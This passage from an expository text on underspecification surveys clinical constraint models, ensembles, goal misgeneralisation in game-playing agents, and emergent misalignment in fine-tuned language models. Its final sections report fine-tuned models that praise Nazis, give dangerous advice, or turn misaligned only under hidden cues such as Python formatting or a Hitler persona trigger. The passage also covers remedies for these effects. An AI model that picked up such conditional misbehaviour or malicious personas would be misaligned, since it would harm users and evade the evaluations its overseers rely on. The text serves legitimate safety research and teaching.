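In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on prostate cancer. They predicted whether patients would be alive ten years after surgery or radiation therapy, using 23 inputs and the records of 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005. Their main model was XGBoost, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

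They asked five clinicians how an increase in each input should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. After further discussion with a clinical colleague, they settled on nine inputs for which predicted survival should never rise as the input increases:

- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses;
- four measures of how far the cancer has progressed (the clinical T, N and M stages and the overall stage group);
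- the highest level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood, before treatment;
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look.

To check a model, Vallon and colleagues set one input to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each possible value. In an unconstrained model trained on about 68,000 patients, the resulting curves for T stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern went up and down instead of falling steadily, even over ranges with plenty of data. They give these curves as examples and do not report how often unconstrained models broke the nine expectations.

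They then trained XGBoost with the nine expectations as constraints. Such a constraint acts like an infinite penalty on any rule that breaks it, so it can separate tied solutions in the way the designer wants when ordinary weight decay would not. With the constraints, the curves never rose. The AUC was 0.77 with or without them.

Vallon and colleagues varied the degree of underspecification by changing the amount of training data, assuming that smaller datasets allow more solutions. They used 18 dataset sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, and drew 300 random samples of each size.

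| Training patients | Accuracy with constraints | Difference between the two models' predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 to 200 | higher than without | largest |
| 300 to 8,000 | about the same as without | shrinks, then levels off above zero |

The clinicians' knowledge made up for some of the missing examples when there was very little data. With more data, it no longer improved accuracy but still changed the predictions. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that part of the larger difference in small samples is probably noise, so its size does not directly measure how many solutions remain.

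The result also depended on the constraints being right. When Vallon and colleagues reversed them, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or cancer stage, accuracy was significantly lower at every training size. Average accuracy therefore revealed badly wrong constraints, but did not distinguish the model with the original constraints from the unconstrained one.

### What a constraint on direction leaves open

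The nine constraints fix the direction of an effect but not its size. One model could predict a steep fall in survival with each cancer stage and another almost none, and both would satisfy the constraints. The other 14 inputs, which include insurance status and the type of hospital, are unconstrained, so a model could still use them as shortcuts.

Such constraints also can't correct biased data. Vallon and colleagues had to exclude patients who were alive when last contacted but had less than ten years of follow-up, while keeping those who had died within ten years. This exclusion by itself lowers the share of survivors, and a model can satisfy all nine constraints and still underestimate survival. The study shows that the constraints made the models match clinicians' expectations with little loss of performance. It doesn't show that the constraints made the models more reliable in other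 hospitals, because it did not test them under a distribution shift.

The method needs inputs that clinicians can interpret. They can say that a higher cancer stage should not improve survival, but nobody knows whether a brighter pixel in a retinal photograph should raise the risk of disease. Image models would need a different kind of requirement, such as giving the same answer when two cameras photograph the same eye.

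The same knowledge is also hard to get from clinicians by showing them predictions. In a separate experiment, six clinicians compared constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients, using charts of the five inputs that mattered most to each prediction. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more, but the overall result suggests that clinicians can state a sensible rule without being able to tell from one patient's chart which model follows it.

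### Using several models at once

An *ensemble* is a group of models whose predictions a developer combines, usually by averaging. Comparing the individual predictions can reveal cases where the training data did not determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test images, but on 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. A hospital could use such disagreement to decide which cases need a doctor's attention.

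Averaging models in an ensemble also makes results less dependent on the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected measurements from earlier medical imaging studies. In one task, detecting cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the standard deviation of AUC between seeds was 2.4 points for single models and 0.5 for ensembles.

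Variation of this size can also make comparisons between methods unreliable. If each method's score has a standard deviation of one point between seeds, the difference between two methods' scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Under the formula that Sanchez and colleagues use, a method that leads by one point then has about a 24% chance of being no better than the other, however large the test set is. They estimated seed variation on small datasets and expect it to be lower on larger ones.

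Ensembles can make explanations more consistent too. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed. On one dataset of home-loan applications, two networks agreed on the five most important inputs and the direction of their effects 6% of the time, while two ensembles of four networks agreed 25% of the time. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout because these might have reduced the variation they were studying, so normally regularised networks could disagree less. Some datasets needed more than 20 networks per ensemble for close agreement, which takes a lot of computation.

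However, the models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. When some models that tie on the test set handle a new situation well and others badly, averaging can dilute the good models' predictions. On pixelated images, D'Amour and colleagues found that an ensemble of all 50 networks never did better than the best single network. Finding that network requires a stress test, so someone has to know what to test. If all the models share a shortcut, as the networks that Shah and colleagues combined did, comparing their predictions will not reveal it.

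## A game-playing agent that runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin

Agents that learn to play video games can also share a shortcut, which can make them appear to pursue the wrong goal. In *reinforcement learning*, a network called an agent acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards rather than labelled examples. Training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the total reward it collects is its *return*. Two policies with different goals can earn the same return in training if both goals lead to the same actions there.

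Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a tie in CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels and always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward.

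### Moving the coin

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them in a way that fits a different goal.

The agent often touches the coin by accident on its way, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that picked at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their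 agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and larger shares reduced it further. Small changes in position can be less effective. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

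The unintended rules "go right" and "go to the wall" both fit the CoinRun training levels. The agent has two outputs that share most of their layers. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts future reward, which training uses to judge the actor's choices. On 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor to go right, although both were trained on the same rewards.

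### Colour or shape

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places so that the agent couldn't rely on position. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It had learned to go to the yellow object rather than to the line. Both goals fit the training reward, so going to the yellow object is a mistake only because the designer intended the agent to go to the line.

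Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then had them choose between two objects in mazes. In contrast to the earlier experiment, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so something more specific, such as the look of the objects, must have caused the difference.

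The order of training also mattered. Of the 108 agents, 96 learned to reach one object and then trained on a second. They kept a preference for features of the first object, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents preferred it more strongly and learned less about the second object's other feature. As with the image classifiers that started from a fit to random labels, the result depended on the starting point of the later training.

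### Why skill on new levels does not settle the goal

CoinRun is one of a set of games designed to test whether agents play well on levels they have not seen. An agent trained on a few levels can memorise a sequence of moves for each, which is a contrived solution. Training on 100,000 varied levels makes this impractical, so it favours general skills such as jumping over obstacles. But the coin is at the far right of every level, so this variety does not separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

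Suppose an agent gets past a level's obstacles with probability s and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs to the right both earn 10s on average. Anything that raises s, such as more levels or a better architecture, raises both returns equally. A bias towards rules that work on new levels has the same effect, because both policies can use the same rules to avoid monsters. Testing on held-out levels of the same kind measures s but doesn't reveal which goal the agent has learned. Once the coin is moved, the coin-seeking policy still earns about 10s, while the policy that runs to the right earns a reward only if the coin happens to lie on its path.

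Some other preference has to determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended goal when it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback than the intended one. The network does not need to recognise a coin to run to the right.

Greater skill can even make the outcome worse. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. In training it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot expertly and collected one penalty after another, although its inputs included the rewards it was receiving. Acting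 at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. (In their usage, a "goal" is a description of behaviour and does not imply that the network represents one internally.)

### Making the worst level count

In July 2025, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed changing which levels the agent trains on. Their method uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return on a level. Writing V(π; θ) for the average return of policy π on level θ, its regret there is

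G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The true goal is the one the reward measures, and a *proxy goal* is a different goal, such as reaching the end of the level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* by an amount C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment.

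No training procedure finds the exact optimum, so they assume only that it gets within some distance ε of it. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove two results:

- **Maximising average return.** If α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best average training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and falls more than βC short of the best true return.
- **Minimising worst-case regret.** Every policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best true return in use, whatever the mix of levels.

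In the first proof, the proxy policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In the second proof, a policy that can observe the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level and on any mix of levels.

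For example, we can compare two maze-running mice using invented returns, where the best possible return is 1 on every level. One mouse always runs to the corner of the maze, and the other heads for the cheese but takes some wrong turns.

| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average, 1% elsewhere | Average, 5% elsewhere | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
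| To the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 |
| To the cheese, with wrong turns | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When the cheese is away from its usual place in only 1% of levels, training to maximise average performance favours the wrong goal, whereas training to minimise worst-case regret favours the right one however rare those levels are.

The theory leaves out inductive bias, so the first result shows that the wrong goal is possible but not that it is likely. The second result requires much more from training, because getting within ε of the best on the worst level is harder than doing so on average. Its guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't observe the whole level.

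Group DRO similarly gave more weight to rare groups of bird photographs, but it needed a group label for every image. Calculating regret requires only the reward and an estimate of the best possible return. Subtracting the agent's return from that estimate is essential. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained on the levels with the lowest *return*, about 80% of the selected levels in most runs of one maze game were impossible to solve, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents did not even learn to play ordinary levels. An impossible level has zero regret, so a search for high regret does not select it.

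### Mice, cheese and keys

They tested the idea in three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The last column gives the approximate share that ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
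| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

In the third game, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key was useful. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. One of them, PLR, finds candidates by sampling from the ordinary training levels. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could make variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

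With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret worked best, resisting goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods took nearly twice as long to run, because they also had to play levels to estimate regret. Running ordinary training for longer helped in the dish game when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

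The researchers also used the dish game to test the remedy against a known inductive bias. They had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, which favoured the dish. With a single copy of each, ordinary training worked fairly well even when distinguishing levels were rare, but extra copies of the dish's position made it much more likely to fail. The encoding helped determine which solution the agent learned, as with the sensor that reported in millimetres. The regret-based methods performed about equally well regardless of the number of copies.

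The regret-based methods did less well where regret was hard to estimate. The exact calculation used a program that solved each maze, and such a program is rarely available for a realistic task. The practical version assumed that the highest return the agent had achieved on a level was the best possible. In the keys game, an agent seldom earns a high return on a distinguishing level by chance, so this estimate of the best return was too low and the agent's regret looked small. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. In the other games, the practical methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, and some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

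### Levels that separate the goals

The methods in the main experiments failed when none of the training levels was distinguishing, because they had no such levels to find. ACCEL succeeded even in this case when the researchers let its edits move the cheese to a random place or change the numbers of keys and chests.

Minimax regret can therefore break the tie between policies that do equally well on the training levels by changing which situations count in training. Weight decay or a change of architecture favours one of the tied policies, possibly the wrong one. But if no available level separates the two goals, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly has zero regret on every level, and the tie remains.

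The designer does not have to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but the level generator has to vary whatever separates that goal from the right one. A CoinRun generator that varied only the terrain and the monsters would never place the coin away from the end of the level. The reward also has to be correct on the unusual levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. This is easy to ensure for a coin or a piece of cheese. If the designer's reward is unreliable in rare situations, however, searching for high-regret levels could bring more of those situations into training and teach the agent to pursue the mistaken reward.

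## Language models that generalise too broadly from narrow fine-tuning

A language model fine-tuned on examples of misbehaviour in one kind of conversation can learn to misbehave in all kinds. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). It sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and his co-authors named this *emergent misalignment*. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of answers were misaligned for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

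At least two rules fit training data in which every prompt asks for code and every answer contains insecure code. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. The broad rule is to behave maliciously with everyone. Both rules produce the same answers to coding requests, so testing the model on held-out coding requests can't show which one it learned. The narrow rule might seem the natural choice, since the model already behaved well in other conversations and would not have to change there.

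Betley and his co-authors also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code after rewriting the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. The answers were the same in both datasets, so the cause must be what the answers imply about the assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field at a time. All eight datasets caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did, so the effect isn't specific to code. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong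 advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about how to misbehave than a written example does. They take the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

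Links of this kind don't depend on bad data. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings all obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the transformer prompts that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still followed the first, in this case by adding two b's.

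It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. No training string starts with "abaa", so the loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. To confirm this, Reizinger and colleagues trained two more models with an extra loss term, using helpful examples of such continuations for one model and misleading examples for the other. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule.

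In real text, few beginnings are impossible, but many are so rare that they hardly affect a model's average loss. Suppose two models differ only on one text in a million, where the second gives the right continuation a thousandth of the probability that the first does. The second model's average loss is higher by only ln(1,000)/1,000,000, or about 0.000007. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In the setting they study, for any model with this ability, there are models with arbitrarily close loss that lack it on long enough prompts.

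They add that two models can compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to fine-tuning. The earlier model that multiplies its input by u and then by v is an example. Its slope is uv, which is 1 both for u = 1, v = 1 and for u = 2, v = ½. A small step of gradient descent changes that slope in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first setting and 4.25 for the second, so the second at first learns from the same new data more than twice as fast.

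### Why the broad rule wins

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) compares the broad and narrow rules directly. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the broad rule. To obtain the narrow one, Soligo and her colleagues added a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour outside the training field. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results. The broad rule is more stable and requires a smaller change to the weights, as measured by the norm of the change. If the penalty is removed after the model has learned the narrow rule, a little further training on the same kind of data makes the misbehaviour spread beyond the field again.

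A calculation with invented numbers shows how these findings could fit together. Let a model's tendency to misbehave be g on ordinary prompts and g + c/3 on coding prompts, where g and c are the changes that fine-tuning makes to two weights. The factor of one third reflects an assumption that the model already represents malice in general strongly, but malice confined to code only weakly. To fit the training data, the tendency on coding prompts must be 1.

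| Solution | g | c | Squared norm | Tendency on ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Broad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest norm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Gradient descent from zero reaches the last row. A heavy enough penalty on g², which penalises behaviour outside the field, moves the model close to the first row. If training then continues without the penalty until the tendency on coding prompts reaches 1.5, each step changes g three times as much as c. As a result, g ends at 0.45 and c at 3.15, and the model misbehaves on ordinary prompts again.

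Efficiency in this sense is also one explanation for grokking. It can be measured in trained models, unlike the description lengths in the counting argument for scheming.

Stability has a theoretical counterpart in *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues. They draw on *singular learning theory*, which studies Bayesian inference over a network's weights. With n examples, the theory prefers the solution for which

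n × (average loss) + k × ln n

is smaller, ignoring lesser terms. The number k measures complexity. It is low when a solution sits in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. As in the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a simple but less accurate solution is preferable until there are enough examples, and between solutions with the same loss, such as the narrow and broad rules on coding requests, the simpler one stays ahead.

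Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not end at the weights this theory predicts. They argue that models that perform equally well in training can generalise differently because their internal structures differ, so behavioural tests alone can't establish that a model is safe.

Experiments support one part of the toy calculation, the ready-made representation of malice. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and trained it on activity from text like GPT-4o's pre-training data. Out of 2.1 million features, they singled out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest corresponds to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

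*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, using a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated fields share before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. But removing them from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%, so the effect depends on where they are removed.

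Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice. They varied how the step size rose and fell during training, but this did not uncover a narrow solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other topics than the other. The apparent advantages shrank as they sampled more answers. They could not tell whether all their runs had reached the same solution or several that generalised equally badly.

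### Keeping the change inside the field

A penalty on changes in behaviour outside the field works where ordinary weight decay might not, because it favours the narrow rule over the broad one. Only the broad rule changes behaviour there, so only the broad rule is penalised. A penalty computed on the training prompts lacks this advantage, since both rules change the model's answers to those prompts.

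Kaczér and colleagues tested the second kind, along with several other remedies. Their penalty, with a strength of 0.1, was on the model's divergence from the original, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each next word on the training data. The other remedies in the table are:

- **Feature penalty:** penalises changes in the model's internal activity on the training data.
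- **Persona vector:** adds an "evil" direction to the internal activity during training, so that the weights don't have to supply it.
- **Evil prompt:** tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
- **Mixed-in chat:** adds 5% ordinary, harmless conversations to the training data.
- **Selected chat:** adds the same amount, but chooses the conversations that best separate aligned from misaligned models.

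The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad legal or medical advice, first for general questions and then for questions in the same field as the advice.

| Remedy | Legal: general | Legal: in field | Medical: general | Medical: in field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Divergence penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
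| Feature penalty | 26.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 |
| Persona vector | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Evil prompt | 16.5 | 18.1 | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| Mixed-in chat | 2.3 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| Selected chat | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

The last two rows come closest to a narrow solution, with in-field misbehaviour almost unchanged and misbehaviour elsewhere nearly gone. The divergence penalty reduced both, but it cut general misalignment by about 92% and in-field misalignment by only 62% and 31%. This is a larger effect than we would expect from the argument about ties, perhaps because the penalty stops the model changing before the misbehaviour has spread far.

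The divergence penalty can also prevent a model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues devised an arithmetic task in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the first version of the task to 30%, but with the penalty it stayed at zero, because the penalty favours the original model's behaviour, which was wrong here. The persona vector failed in a different setting, reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a remedy but fell to 38% with the vector at full strength.

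Mixed-in chat breaks the tie with evidence. Ordinary conversations are examples on which the two rules disagree, and 5% was enough to make a large difference. To select the most useful conversations, Kaczér and colleagues scored each one by

(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss),

with a small constant added to the denominator for stability. A high score means that misaligned models find the good answer much less likely than an aligned model does. They used misaligned models trained on *other* fields, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance which field will cause trouble. They also discarded refusals, which scored highly but made the model's general answers less coherent.

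These scores come from single runs, but other work also supports a strong effect from ordinary chat. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models, using two small open models and three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat as half of the data. Only one of the six showed significant broad misalignment, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found that later training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment of a model already trained on insecure code.

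### Explaining the bad examples away

The "evil prompt" row is a version of *inoculation prompting*, which changes what the bad examples imply without changing the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

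The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, while the models kept the narrow behaviour. One of the other two datasets consists of harmless but unusual artistic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet fine-tuning on it also caused some broad misalignment.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Training a model on an answer raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. If a malicious answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model can fit the example by doing what it would already do when told to be evil, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

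Two of their tests support this. In one, an instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the flawed code had no protective effect. In the other, they taught a model that an assistant with a certain name has a certain habit, and instructions that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, adds that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait in the original model, the more it tends to suppress the learning of that trait.

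The method works better in some models than in others. In the 7B model that Kaczér and colleagues used, the evil prompt removed only about a third of the general misalignment caused by fine-tuning on legal advice, and half of that caused by medical advice. It was more effective in the 32B version, but it also suppressed the narrow behaviour there.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

The mixed data also fit a third rule, under which the model behaves badly in general, but only when the conversation resembles the bad examples. This solution is contrived because it depends on a condition that neither the ordinary chat nor the usual tests cover. Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies lead to this rule.

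Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat and asked them standard questions about topics such as boredom or making money. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. This instruction is harmless, but it makes the prompt resemble the coding examples.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
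| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the Python format, a model trained on 90% insecure code gives misaligned answers that have nothing to do with insecure code. It therefore hasn't learned the narrow rule, although on the standard questions even this model seems to have. A low general score can't show that a remedy has produced a narrow solution unless the questions include cues from the training data.

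The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless and without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip.

Training on ordinary chat *after* the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate on the standard questions. The models trained on insecure code for teaching also had a hidden trigger for misalignment. When a question came with a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

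Inoculation can create cues of its own. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on data from another study by Betley and co-authors, who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions about personal matters. The answers to these questions match Adolf Hitler's biography (the favourite composer is Wagner, for example), and the questions share an unusual formatting instruction. After training, the model behaves normally without this instruction, but with it the model often claims to be Hitler and becomes broadly misaligned. A rule that gives the 90 odd answers would fit the data, but the model combined the answers into a character and attached that character to the format.

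Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked the models for their names, always in the unusual format. Without inoculation, the models had called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the behaviour in a substantial share of answers. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so these results show only that inoculation can leave the behaviour this easy to trigger.

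The problem is smaller when a model learns from its own answers, which is closer to how developers use inoculation in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt and showed no misalignment under two similar prompts. When the answers came from another model, the rate under the training prompt was 21.6%. In a related test, Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

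### How far the finding extends

Several groups have now produced broad misalignment by training models on narrow data. They have done so in models from different developers and with both supervised and reinforcement learning, so the existence of the effect is well established. Researchers are less certain why it occurs and how reliably, and much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from a few open models, especially the Qwen family.

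Another explanation is that fine-tuning erases some of a model's earlier safety training, in which case the model would be misbehaving because it forgot that training rather than because it learned a rule from the data. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the earlier model matters. On two larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated modestly (about 0.3 on average) with those of the model before it had any training as an assistant. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and bad advice made it broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

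The question-and-answer format of the examples may also matter, perhaps more than who wrote them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found human-written documents that match the misaligned persona features. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Zhang and colleagues, however, caused broad misalignment with human answers to chemistry questions on an online forum. The forum's least popular answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the most popular caused some.

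The preference for the broad rule may also depend on how researchers fine-tune the model. Many experiments on open models use *low-rank* fine-tuning, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights and a rank of 32, this leaves 320,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that, in Qwen2.5, data with hidden harm caused broad misalignment only under a limited-capacity method of this kind. That would fit the efficiency account, because a tight limit on the change favours the rule that needs a smaller change. Results from low-rank training may therefore not carry over to fine-tuning that adjusts every weight.

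Some apparent findings about reversing the effect come from details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

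## Inferring what people want from what they do

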